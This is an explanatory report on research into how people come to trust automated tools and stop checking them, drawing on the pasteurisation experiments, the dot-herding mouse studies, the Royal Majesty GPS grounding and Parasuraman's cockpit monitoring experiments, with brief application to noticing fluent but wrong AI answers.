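# Why people stop checking tools they trust, and what this means for noticing AI errors

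## How people come to trust a tool

Human factors researchers study how people work with machines, including people's trust in automation. Much of the early work concerned factories, ships and aircraft, where automatic controllers took over tasks that operators had done by hand and left the operators to supervise. Researchers wanted to know when people depend on such a system, when they refuse to use it, and whether they notice when it goes wrong. The same questions apply to a chatbot that answers a medical query, or to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code over many steps and asks a person to approve some of them.

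For example, a driver with a new navigation system may at first try it on roads they already know, compare its route with the one they would have chosen, and check the road signs before each turn. If the routes are good, some months later the driver may type in an address, listen for the next instruction, and think about the traffic or the meeting ahead, without ever having decided to stop checking.

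### Trust, reliance, monitoring and verification

Several things changed in that driver, and people often don't distinguish them in ordinary speech. Trust is a person's expectation that a system will do its job in a situation where its failure could harm them. Reliance is acting on the system's output, with or without checking it. Monitoring is watching a system at work for signs of failure. Verification is comparing a particular output with independent information before acting on it, as the driver does when reading a road sign before taking the turn.

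Each of these can change while the others stay the same. On a short trip, a driver may leave the system off because typing in the address takes longer than it saves, so reliance falls without any loss of trust. In a foreign city, a driver who thinks poorly of the system may follow it anyway because there is no other guide. One driver glances at the screen every few seconds to see that the marker is still following the car, but never compares an instruction with a road sign. Another ignores the screen for an hour of motorway but reads the sign at the exit. A driver who has lost trust in the system after a bad detour may check no more than before, because heavy traffic leaves no time.

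This report follows *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, in defining trust as an attitude towards an agent, human or machine, on which a person depends under uncertainty. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the act of doing so. To sort out these definitions, Lee and See used a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Whether trust leads to reliance depends partly on workload, the effort of switching the system on, the time available and the person's confidence in their own skill. The distinction also matters for studying why people stop checking, because if "trusting" a system meant checking it less, the claim that people check less when they trust more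 would be true by definition and no experiment could test it.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which a person can base trust: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does now and has done in the past, such as how often a navigation system has taken a driver to the right address. Process is how the system works. A driver who knows that it calculates routes from a stored map has a reason to doubt it on a road that opened last month. Purpose is what the designers made the system for. A lorry driver using a system designed for cars has reason to be cautious about low bridges, however good its record.

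People also use one kind of information to infer another. A long run of good routes suggests that the method is sound, and knowing the method helps the driver guess how good untried routes will be. Trust tends to be sturdier when it rests on several bases rather than one, according to the research on relationships between people that Lee and See reviewed.

Which basis comes first is less clear. Bonnie Muir, an early theorist of trust in machines, proposed that trust begins with predictability, moves on to dependability and ends in faith. When she tested the idea with Neville Moray, faith came first. Lee and See suggest this is because a new user has no record of performance to go on but often has a written description of what the system is for. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the experiment with 12 male students and found neither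 order. In that experiment and in her later studies of engineering students and of drivers in a partly automated car, dependability was generally the best predictor of trust from start to finish. The sequence of stages therefore looks doubtful, though her studies did support the simpler claim that trust grows with use.

Hearsay also affects how much people trust a tool. People respond more slowly to a warning system that has raised false alarms, but Lee and See describe an experiment in which gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this slowing. A person can therefore trust a tool a good deal before seeing how it performs.

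Trust in a system is good when it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See add two requirements. Trust should have resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust. It should also have specificity, meaning that it depends on what the system is being used for and when. For example, a driver might trust a sat-nav on motorways but doubt it in a district full of roadworks. A driver with only one overall opinion of the sat-nav lacks this specificity, and could be right on average but wrong about a particular trip.

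### The pasteurisation experiments

The best-known measurements of trust rising and falling come from a simulated factory. In work published in 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray had people operate a computer model of a pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. The operators could leave the work to the controllers or take over by hand, and at intervals they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. Researchers call this kind of simulation a microworld. It keeps the essentials of a real system but is simple enough to use in an experiment.

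The experimenters then made parts of the plant fail. Some faults were transient, and afterwards the equipment worked as well as before. Others were continuous, like a permanent bug in a program. In his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), which reports four of these experiments, John Lee found that the effects of both kinds of fault spread over several trials. Trust dropped most sharply at first, then kept falling for a while. It recovered gradually after a transient fault, but under a continuous one it kept declining until the operators understood the problem and learned to work around it.

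Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation fits this pattern. In its simplest form such an equation reads

dT/dt = (L − T) / τ

where T is the operator's current trust, L is the level at which trust would settle if the system went on performing as it now does, and τ is a time constant. The further trust is from L, the faster it moves, so the gap shrinks exponentially. To take an invented figure, if τ were three trials, about 37 per cent of the gap would remain three trials after a repair, 14 per cent after six and 5 per cent after nine. An operator with a large τ would be working for some time with an opinion that suited the machine as it used to be. That cuts both ways: trust lags behind a repair, and it also lags behind a deterioration.

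In the experiments, trust did not recover completely even when the automation did. Lee and See tentatively suggest that this is because operators can see how well a controller runs a pump only while it is in charge. Operators who switch to manual control after a fault therefore do not see the evidence that would restore their trust. People who use the system see it succeed, which builds their trust and encourages them to keep using it. Small initial differences between operators can therefore lead one towards fully automatic control and another towards fully manual control.

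The loss of trust was also fairly specific. A fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar, independent controllers. This suggests that one bad experience does not make people distrust automation in general, at least when they can see which part failed. Predictability mattered as much as size, and a small fault with erratic effects damaged trust more than a large, constant error. In later replications, Jieun Lee found that faults could have relatively small effects on trust in the process-control task, though she agreed that error-free experience repairs the damage.

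Whether operators used the automation depended on their confidence in their own skill as well as their trust in the controller. They tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low, and automatic control when the reverse was true. Lee built a statistical model from trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing preference, which together accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three controllers. This is a strong result, but the model predicts use of the automation, which is a form of reliance, rather than how closely anyone checked.

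Lee and See cite a study of a navigation aid in which self-confidence had a similar effect. The aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew, who could find their way without the aid, than among drivers in an unfamiliar city.

Operators were also more willing to switch from automatic to manual control than the reverse. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) describes operators who left automatic control when faults made it impossible. When disturbances spoiled their manual control, very few switched to automatic, and they persisted by hand even when this led to catastrophic failure. Effort does not explain this, because engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as a manual command. These operators erred towards doing too much themselves rather than depending too much on the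 automation.

It is uncertain how far the results apply to a phone or a chatbot, because the operators' job was to supervise the system and they could switch to manual control with one command. Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, had reason to expect that people's trust depends on the kind of technology. They noted that earlier studies with more consumer-oriented systems had not compared different kinds within the same study.

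### Complacency and automation bias

Relying on automation too little and relying on it too much both cause problems. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley use "disuse" to mean neglecting a useful system and "misuse" to mean relying on it too much. One form of misuse is overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

Two further terms describe how people miss a system's errors. Complacency is monitoring or verifying a system less than the situation warrants, and so missing failures or finding them late. Automation bias is using a system's advice instead of searching for information and weighing it oneself. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey point out that researchers had usually studied the two separately, and argue that they overlap and that attention is central to both.

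Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a driver misses a motorway exit because the navigation system gave no instruction, even though a large sign named the destination. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when a driver follows an instruction to turn left into a one-way street against the traffic, despite a sign forbidding the turn.

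The word "warrants" matters in the definition of complacency because checking takes time and attention, and a person who constantly checks a very reliable system will neglect something else. Lee and See mention Moray's proposal that operators may sample a system about as often as they should, given the effort of looking and the chance of a failure. Someone who monitors this way will still miss a failure now and then, so a missed error doesn't show that a person was complacent unless there is also a standard for how much checking would have been right.

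### A chain of four links

A common explanation of why people miss the errors of good tools is that good performance raises trust, and trust shifts a person's attention from the tool to the task, so they check the tool less and miss more errors. This effect can reinforce itself, because a user who doesn't notice an error has no reason to trust the tool less.

To show that good performance raises trust, an experimenter has to vary how well a system works and have the same people rate their trust in it as its performance changes. The pasteurisation experiments did this, and the link between performance and trust starts out as the best-supported part of the explanation.

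To test whether trust affects attention, researchers need to record where people look separately from what they say about their trust. Some evidence of this kind exists. In his fourth experiment, Lee found that operators monitored untrusted automation more often, and Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation Part II*, found an inverse relationship between trust and monitoring. These are associations, and the causation might go the other way, because an operator who seldom looks at a controller sees few of its faults and so keeps a good opinion of it. Workload could also explain the association. A person with three jobs looks less at each of them, whatever they think of the automation, which is why experimenters with simulated engine gauges varied the number of tasks. People can also stop paying attention to a tool without judging whether to trust it, as practised computer users do with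 a mouse. The cleanest test would hold reliability and workload constant and change only trust, perhaps by giving two groups different accounts of the same system's reputation.

Monitoring is a kind of attention, so people who pay less attention to a tool monitor it less, almost by definition. Whether they also verify its output less is an open question. A nurse, for example, may compare every label with the prescription because a rule requires it, while thinking about the patient. To answer the question, studies would have to count acts of verification separately from glances at the system.

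Finally, to test whether less checking means more missed errors, researchers need to plant errors, provide independent information that would expose them, and log who consults it. If people open the right display and still do not notice the error, more checking of the same kind will not help much. Researchers also need to compare these people with others who work without the tool, because they miss things too.

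Evidence for each link would not show how much the whole chain explains. In a simple linear chain with no other connections, correlations multiply. If trust correlated at 0.5 with attention to the task, attention at 0.5 with reduced checking, and reduced checking at 0.5 with missed errors, trust would correlate with missed errors at only 0.125. A trust questionnaire would then be a poor way to predict who will miss an error.

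## A faulty mouse and a silent navigation fault

Skill with a tool may be enough to move a person's attention from the tool to the task, as when a practised computer user attends to the work on screen rather than the mouse. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger described this kind of tool use in *Being and Time* (1927).

### Tools in and out of attention

Heidegger's example was a hammer. Someone driving in nails thinks about the thing they are building and is hardly aware of the hammer's weight, shape or colour. Heidegger called a tool in this condition "ready-to-hand". A plainer name is a transparent tool, meaning one that its user acts through without attending to it. (In discussions of AI, "transparent" often means nearly the opposite, a system whose makers disclose how it works.)

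If the hammer is too heavy or the board has an awkwardly placed knot, the carpenter has to attend to the hammer and the board while still trying to use them. The hammer is then "unready-to-hand". A carpenter who stops work to consider the hammer's weight or colour is treating it as an object with properties, which Heidegger called "present-at-hand". He thought people spend most of their time absorbed in skilled activity and seldom inspect things in this detached way.

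The computer scientist Terry Winograd and his co-author Fernando Flores brought these ideas into software design in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). They used "breakdown" to mean a disturbance that makes the user attend to the tool itself. Someone writing on a word processor thinks of words and sees them appear, and notices the keyboard only when a letter fails to show up. Designers cannot prevent every breakdown, so Winograd and Flores wanted them to anticipate breakdowns and help users see what had happened and respond. The typist, though, can see at once that something is wrong.

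### The dot-herding experiments

For decades the evidence for Heidegger's account was whether readers recognised their own experience in it. Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, set out to test part of it in the laboratory. They had students play a computer game in which the mouse moved a green dot, the pointer, and a blue dot, the target, kept moving away from it. The player had to hold the target inside a grey circle in the middle of the screen, rather as a sheepdog holds a sheep in a pen. About thirty times a second the program updated the target's position by the rule

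t(n+1) = t(n) + a[t(n) − p(n+1)] + bη

where t is the position of the target, p is the position of the pointer, a and b are constants, and η is a random nudge. The further the target was from the pointer, the larger its next step away, much as a pole balanced on a fingertip falls faster the more it tilts.

The students counted backwards aloud by threes while they played. About thirty seconds into a one-minute trial, the pointer began to jump around its proper position. It still roughly followed the mouse, because the experimenters had adjusted the fault to make the game difficult but not impossible. A few seconds later the mouse worked normally again. The students had practised beforehand, but only with a working mouse.

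In the first experiment, six students played six trials each, with a fault lasting three seconds, while a motion tracker recorded the hand on the mouse. The experimenters looked for a pattern called 1/f noise in the small irregularities of its movement. Any irregular movement can be broken down into slow and fast fluctuations. In white noise, like the hiss of an untuned radio, all of them are equally strong and each moment is unrelated to the last. In 1/f noise, a fluctuation twice as fast has half the power, so slow drifts dominate and the hand's movement now is related to its movement some time ago.

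To measure this, Dotov and colleagues summed the hand's sideways acceleration over time, split the running total into blocks of length n, and calculated F(n), the typical deviation from a straight line within each block. Repeating this with different block lengths gives an exponent α in the relation F(n) ∝ n^α. When blocks are four times as long, the deviation doubles for white noise (α = 0.5) and quadruples for ideal 1/f noise (α = 1).

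α was clearly above 0.5 while the mouse worked, dropped significantly during the fault, and recovered afterwards. The experimenters had predicted that the movement would lose its 1/f character altogether during the fault, but α stayed just above the white-noise level. They argued that this fits Heidegger's account, in which a tool that obstructs its user is still partly usable. The method may also have made the drop look smaller, because each block of data lasted five seconds and so included at least two seconds of normal use.

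Dotov and colleagues read the 1/f pattern as a sign that hand and mouse were working as one system, which the fault disrupted. In a reanalysis of the same data, *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality*, Nie, Dotov and Chemero (2011) conceded that systems made of separate components can also produce 1/f noise, which weakens that inference. They instead measured how far small and large fluctuations follow different exponents. The average of this measure fell from 0.236 before the fault to 0.202 during it, which supported their view, but it stayed at 0.199 once the mouse was working normally again, which they had not predicted.

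Another difficulty is that movement can change in this way when no tool has failed. In *Bee-ing In the World*, Sanches de Oliveira, Riehm and Annand had ten students in virtual-reality headsets follow a virtual bee with their gaze. The bee became invisible, leaving only its buzz to follow, and then the buzz stopped indicating a direction. As the students lost information, a similar exponent, calculated from their aiming error, rose from about 0.33 to 0.52 to 0.68. The researchers also doubt that a player with a faulty mouse notices it as a separate object. They think the player keeps using it within the game, with movements that make sense as attempts to correct or identify the fault.

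The second experiment bears more directly on attention. Thirteen students each played one trial with a six-second fault while counting down aloud from 400. The experimenters used video recordings to tally how many numbers each student spoke in every six-second interval. They excluded two students who had let the target escape and two who had stopped counting and never resumed. Among the remaining nine, counting slowed significantly during the fault, then returned to a rate not significantly different from the rate before it. Nie and colleagues describe the rate during the fault as close to zero. Excluding the two who stopped counting probably made the drop look smaller than it was, and the recovery more complete.

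The result shows that the fault took up capacity the students had been using to count, but not that they were now attending to the mouse. Dotov and colleagues acknowledge that they tracked attention only indirectly. The students might have been concentrating harder on the blue dot because the game had become harder. A useful comparison would have been a group with a working mouse and a target that suddenly became more difficult to control. If that group's counting had fallen as far, the drop with the faulty mouse would not have been evidence about tools in particular.

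A follow-up, *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand* (Dotov, Nie and colleagues, 2017), came closer to measuring what people noticed. It used a stronger disturbance of the link between hand and pointer. The players' control got worse, but they remembered more features that were irrelevant to the task, and a second experiment replicated both results. Physiological measurements indicated that the change did not necessarily involve a stress response. One would expect better memory for irrelevant features if people had stopped looking through the tool to the task and begun to notice the objects in front of them. But this does not show that they examined the mouse or worked out what was wrong with it.

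In all of these experiments, the pointer jumped about while the player was controlling it, so nobody could miss the fault. The experiments therefore cannot show what happens when a tool goes wrong but remains as easy to use as before.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The passenger ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 and later ran aground on a shoal with 1,509 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events in its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The signal returned briefly, but at about 13:12 it failed for the rest of the voyage.

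The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. It did not account for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship to the west-southwest. By the following evening the ship was about 17 nautical miles off its track, an average drift of roughly half a mile an hour. At 22:25 on 10 June it ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB says that the crew failed to detect the problem for more than 34 hours, which is about the time between the ship leaving the pier and running aground. The final loss of the signal came about 33 hours before the grounding.

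The receiver signalled the change with a one-second series of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm. It then continuously displayed "SOL", meaning that it had no valid satellite position, and "DR", for dead reckoning. The letters were very small, on a screen 3 inches high and 3.5 inches wide, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console. The installer had not connected it to a louder external alarm. At the console, where the officer on watch spent most of his time, a radar map continued to show the ship on its intended track.

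The map still looked normal because the autopilot was not programmed to check whether the receiver had marked its positions as invalid. The receiver, made by Raytheon, marked its dead-reckoned positions this way but still labelled them as coming from a GPS. The autopilot's designers, at STN Atlas, expected a GPS without satellites to send blank fields or an unchanging position. The autopilot did have an alarm that sounded if the GPS position and its own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. But both positions were now calculated from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed, and the alarm did not sound as both became increasingly wrong.

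The officers were still checking in the ordinary sense. They plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, and the ship's master regularly visited or telephoned the bridge to ask about progress. But they took the hourly positions from the GPS receiver, so the chart repeated the receiver's error and provided no independent information that could reveal it.

Plotting also required officers to read coordinates off the same small screen that displayed "SOL" and "DR". All of them testified that they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them. Psychologists have found that people can look at the relevant information and still not register that it shows an error, which may be called looking without seeing. Nobody had recorded where the officers looked, but the NTSB inferred something of this kind from their testimony and from tests in which the display worked properly.

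The crew had independent information throughout. The ship carried a second positioning system, Loran-C, which used radio transmitters on land and showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The navigator and the chief officer said they had compared the two systems from time to time, and the chief officer recalled a difference of only about a mile that afternoon. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking them, because regular comparisons should have revealed the growing gap. Someone had also left the depth alarm at zero, the setting for harbours. At its usual setting of three metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

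That evening the crew came across several signs that the ship was in the wrong place. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles west of the lanes, that happened to appear at the expected time. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it directly, and he later said the displays had made confirmation seem unnecessary.

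The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights not normally visible from the traffic lanes, and later blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged each report but took no action. He never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy.

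Trust in the GPS may have led the ship's officers to check it less. The NTSB suggests that after more than three years of reliable service, they may have felt they no longer needed a second source. But nobody measured their trust, and the second officer had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier, so he would have had to rely on his colleagues' word for most of that record. The investigators also blamed the company's training, the design of the equipment and the second officer's failure to act.

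### Faults that disturb use and faults that do not

The mouse and the GPS both failed while someone was relying on them, but only the mouse's failure interfered with what its user was doing. The player's hand movements stopped having their usual effect, while the officers could still read a position, plot it and watch the ship follow its line on the map. When a fault disrupts someone's use of a tool, their attention returns to the tool, or at least to the work of using it, and without that disruption they have no such prompt.

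Two cases this different are weak support for a general rule. One was a short game with students, and the other was a voyage with a poorly designed bridge system, imperfect training and an officer who misled his captain. Accident reports also overrepresent faults that people missed, because there is no inquiry when an officer spots a dead GPS after an hour and reconnects the cable.

A closer comparison is with the Royal Majesty's earlier GPS faults, when interference or an obstructed antenna degraded the signal. The receiver chirped and displayed the same letters, but the radar map also jumped about and the autopilot's alarm usually went off. The crew noticed, named the problem "chopping", and worked out by trial and error how to keep the map steady until the signal returned. So officers on the same ship recognised GPS failures that disrupted the map but missed one that didn't. The jumping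 map and the alarm usually came together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The earlier faults may even have made the last one harder to detect, because they led the crew to expect obvious signs of a GPS failure.

A silent fault can also become a noticeable one. At about 22:20 the ship suddenly veered to port and then to starboard, and the second officer switched to manual steering at once. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The drift had finally produced a breakdown, about five minutes before the ship ran aground. The NTSB recommended loud alarms that somebody has to silence, which are a simple example of designing a system to expose its limits. Such an alarm would have interrupted the crew's work much earlier.

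A fluent wrong answer from an AI system seems more like the GPS fault than the faulty mouse, though this is an inference, since neither case involved a chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine wants a readable answer that they can act on. If the reply stops halfway or turns into garbled text, they have to deal with that before they can proceed. But a reply can be well written and still give the wrong dose, and they can then act on it as easily as if the dose were right. Asking the same chatbot to confirm the dose may resemble the hourly plotting, if the second answer rests on the same mistake as the first.

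Some wrong answers do cause a breakdown. Code with a missing bracket may fail to run, and a pharmacist may question a dose that a layperson would accept. Whether an error disturbs use depends on what the person knows and does next, as well as on the answer. On the Royal Majesty, unfamiliar lights and discoloured water were evidence of the error that nobody had to look for, yet the officer on watch still relied on the display. A person asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may see no such evidence unless they look for it.

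## Engine gauges and radar screens watched by automation

In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues used a simulated cockpit to study how well people notice failures in automation. They made an automatic system fail, counted the failures people caught, and changed what else those people had to do. The Royal Majesty investigators could not rerun the voyage with a lighter workload to see whether the officers would have noticed the fault, and nobody had recorded where the officers were looking.

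### Three tasks and an imperfect monitor

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

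Each participant had three tasks on one screen. In one window, they used a joystick to keep a drifting symbol in the centre. In another, they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. The third window contained four temperature and pressure gauges, whose pointers constantly moved a little around the middle of the scale. During a malfunction, one pointer moved around a point above or below the middle instead.

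Participants worked the joystick and the pumps by hand, while an automatic monitor watched the gauges. When the monitor caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on. The participant had ten seconds from the start of the malfunction to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge before the fault disappeared by itself. Like the ship's GPS fault, and unlike the jumping mouse pointer, a missed malfunction did not interfere with the participant's other tasks.

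Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute period. The monitor always caught 14 of them (88 per cent) for some participants and always caught nine (56 per cent) for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. This left participants with either two or seven malfunctions to catch in each period.

Before the experiment, participants practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes. The experimenters then told them that the computer would monitor the gauges and that they should focus on the joystick and the fuel. They added that the monitor was not completely reliable, and that participants had to supervise it and deal with anything it missed.

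When the monitor's reliability was constant, participants caught 33 per cent of its failures. When its reliability varied, they caught 82 per cent.

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this kind of difference from psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". A person forms an attitude toward a device when first using it, and using it again in the same way reinforces that attitude. People would therefore make up their minds early about a monitor that performed equally well in every ten-minute period, but not about one whose performance kept changing. In the 1992 report, the two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes but did in all eleven later periods. That timing fits the prediction, though catching fewer failures is not direct evidence of a person's attitude.

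Frequent failures alone don't seem to explain why the varying group caught more. Participants whose monitor always caught nine malfunctions had seven failures to deal with in each period, compared with an average of four and a half for the varying group, yet they caught far fewer of them. They also didn't do significantly better than participants with the more reliable constant monitor, though that comparison is weak because there were only six people at each constant level if the 24 divided evenly. May, Molloy and Parasuraman later found that people did catch more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who monitored by hand.

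The participants whose monitor varied in reliability were watchful enough to make up for its worse performance. A monitor that always catches 14 of 16 malfunctions and a person who catches a third of the rest together catch about 92 per cent. The varying monitor caught only 11.5 of 16 on average, but with a person catching 82 per cent of the rest, the total is about 95 per cent. This is a rough calculation from group averages, but Parasuraman and colleagues also found that person and computer together did better when reliability varied.

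The calculation doesn't justify making a good monitor worse, because one that caught 99 per cent of malfunctions would beat both combinations even with nobody watching it, as long as it kept working. To see what happened when the monitor stopped working, the experimenters switched it off for the last 20 minutes. People whose monitor's reliability had been constant then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the group whose monitor's reliability had varied.

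### Competition for attention

A common worry is that automation makes people passive, because someone who only watches a machine do their former job may get bored and stop watching. If boredom explained the results in the simulated cockpit, the people whose only task was to watch should have done worst.

Parasuraman and colleagues tested this by giving people the gauges as their only task. People then detected nearly every failure, whether the monitor's reliability was constant or varying. So they could see the failures and keep noticing them through half an hour of watching. They missed failures when they also had to attend to the joystick and the fuel, which suggests that their attention had gone to those tasks.

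Another experiment in the 1992 report supports the idea that these tasks compete. When the computer took over one of the three for ten minutes at a time, people tended to do better on the other two. They tracked the symbol more accurately when the computer managed the fuel or watched the gauges, and they responded to the gauges faster when it did one of the other tasks. The benefit shrank with practice, perhaps because each task came to need less attention.

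In that experiment, the experimenters also programmed the computer to make small lapses in the task it had taken over, such as letting the symbol drift slowly, and asked participants to note these lapses and report them after some of the blocks. Participants reported half of the lapses in tracking, 40 per cent of those in gauge monitoring and a quarter of those in fuel management. The groups had six people each, so the differences between tasks may not mean much, but participants clearly missed many of the lapses while they were busy with something else.

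The people who caught more failures under varying reliability did no worse with the joystick or the fuel, which complicates this account. They would probably have done worse if they had taken attention away from those tasks to watch the gauges. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the group's advantage did not come from such a shift in attention.

Perhaps checking the gauges more lowered scores on the manual tasks too little to show. A malfunction lasted up to ten seconds, and a half-second glance at the gauges every ten seconds would take only 5 per cent of a person's looking time. Fuel-task scores also differed so much between people, at least in the other 1992 experiment, that a small drop would be hard to detect. Or the varying group may have checked the gauges when neither manual task needed attention, while the constant group spent those moments looking at the joystick window.

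On either reading, competing tasks are only part of the explanation. Detection was low when the automation's reliability was constant and people also had other tasks to do. Constant reliability did no harm when people had only the gauges to watch, and doing three tasks at once did much less harm when reliability varied. The experimenters' advice to focus on the manual tasks may also have lowered detection. Everyone received this advice, so it cannot explain the difference between the groups, but people told to give the gauges equal attention might have caught more than a third of the failures.

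### Two hours at a radar screen

An earlier experiment did not find complacency, perhaps because the participants had no competing tasks. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), 40 students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each labeled with its altitude and speed, moved along two flight paths. The students had to notice when three Xs replaced an altitude, which was easy, and when two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which required them to keep comparing labels.

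Half of the students had a computer aid that announced pairs of aircraft at the same altitude. The experimenters told these students that the aid would probably miss a few pairs and that they were its backup. It missed two of the 24 pairs in the session, one about 15 minutes in and the other near the end. Thackray and Touchstone expected the aided students to rely increasingly on the aid and search less, and so become slower and less likely to find the pairs it missed.

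The aided students found 35 of the 40 missed pairs, and students without the aid found 36 of 40 when faced with the same events. The aid affected only the speed of the first detection, which took aided students 28.2 seconds on average and the others 14.1 seconds. A few very slow responses accounted for much of that gap. By the end of the session the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, no longer a significant difference, mainly because the unaided students had slowed down.

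All the misses in both groups came in the last half hour, and both groups reported becoming similarly bored and tired. Two hours of watching evidently wore people down whether or not a computer was helping them. This is more evidence against the idea that automation causes misses by making people passive.

With only 40 opportunities in each group, the experiment could not rule out a difference of ten percentage points in detection, but it would very probably have revealed a gap close to the 49 points found in the simulated cockpit. The obvious difference between the experiments is that the students had only the radar to watch, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

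The layout of the radar task may also have helped. The three Xs replaced the altitude, so students with the aid still had to scan the altitude labels to find them. Thackray and Touchstone measured general scanning by how long students took to find the Xs, and this time was the same with and without the aid. In the cockpit simulation, by contrast, someone could do both manual tasks well without looking at the gauges.

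### Rarer failures, better placement and more practice

Real engine monitors fail much less often than two to seven times in ten minutes, and people might treat such an unreliable monitor differently from one that almost always works. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman had the monitor fail only once in a session. People with other tasks were again worse at catching the failure than people who only monitored. A single failure is more realistic, but it gives only one yes-or-no result per person in each session, so measuring the detection rate precisely takes many people.

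The position of the gauges does not fully explain why people missed failures. In the original simulation, the gauges were away from the centre of the screen, where someone concentrating on the joystick might not see a pointer move. When Parasuraman's group moved them to the centre, people still caught fewer failures under constant reliability.

An hour of extra training did not solve the problem either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. More practice makes the manual tasks easier, which should leave more attention for the gauges, but people may not use that attention to check them. Practising with a steady monitor also gives people longer to get used to it.

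Duley and colleagues (1997) went further than moving the gauges to the centre by laying them over the tracking display, so that people using the joystick had to look straight at them. People still missed failures. If they were looking at the right part of the screen, they must have been attending to the moving symbol and not to the pointers in the same place. Later researchers have also found this kind of looking without seeing when people check a computer's advice against the facts.

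The result also shows a limit to what a designer can achieve by rearranging a screen. Putting the evidence of a failure in front of someone saves them from turning to look at it, but they still have to compare the pointer with where it should be, and the joystick task doesn't require that comparison. A display that made steering harder whenever a gauge was wrong, which Duley's overlay did not do, might work better because the fault would then disturb the person's task.

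### What controllers looked at

In all of these experiments, researchers inferred attention from the failures people missed. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) also recorded eye movements, in a study of air traffic controllers working with an aid that pointed out aircraft on course to come too close together. When the aid failed to point out a conflict, some controllers missed it, and those controllers had looked at the radar less with the aid than without it.

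The radar display showed the aircraft themselves, so it provided evidence of the conflict that did not depend on the aid. The finding therefore connects two steps in the sequence described earlier, because controllers who looked less at this independent information also missed the error it would have revealed. The controllers were also doing a version of their own job, whereas most of the cockpit experiments used people with little experience of the task.

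The link between looking at the radar less and missing more conflicts is still only an association. The experimenters did not assign controllers to look less, and a controller who found the traffic hard to manage might both look less and miss more for that reason. A stronger test would have made some controllers look at the radar more often and checked whether they caught more conflicts. Duley's overlay came close to such a test in the cockpit simulation, where the extra looking was not enough.

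These two results show the limits of eye-tracking. It can show that someone never looked at the radar, and so cannot have read it, but not whether someone who did look was comparing the two aircraft or thinking about a third.

### Ratings of trust

These experiments show that an automatic monitor's performance affects how well people supervise it. The common explanation is that people come to trust a steady monitor and therefore look elsewhere. If so, people who miss more failures should also say that they trust the monitor more.

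Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the comparison of constant and varying reliability and asked participants to rate their trust. They found a difference in monitoring but none in the trust ratings. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had people perform a manual flying task while watching several aircraft displays, and tested whether they caught a single automation failure over three sessions. They found tentative evidence that higher trust went with poorer monitoring.

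The wider evidence is also mixed. In a 2025 review in *Human Factors*, only about half of the studies found the expected pattern, in which people who trusted the automation more looked at it less.

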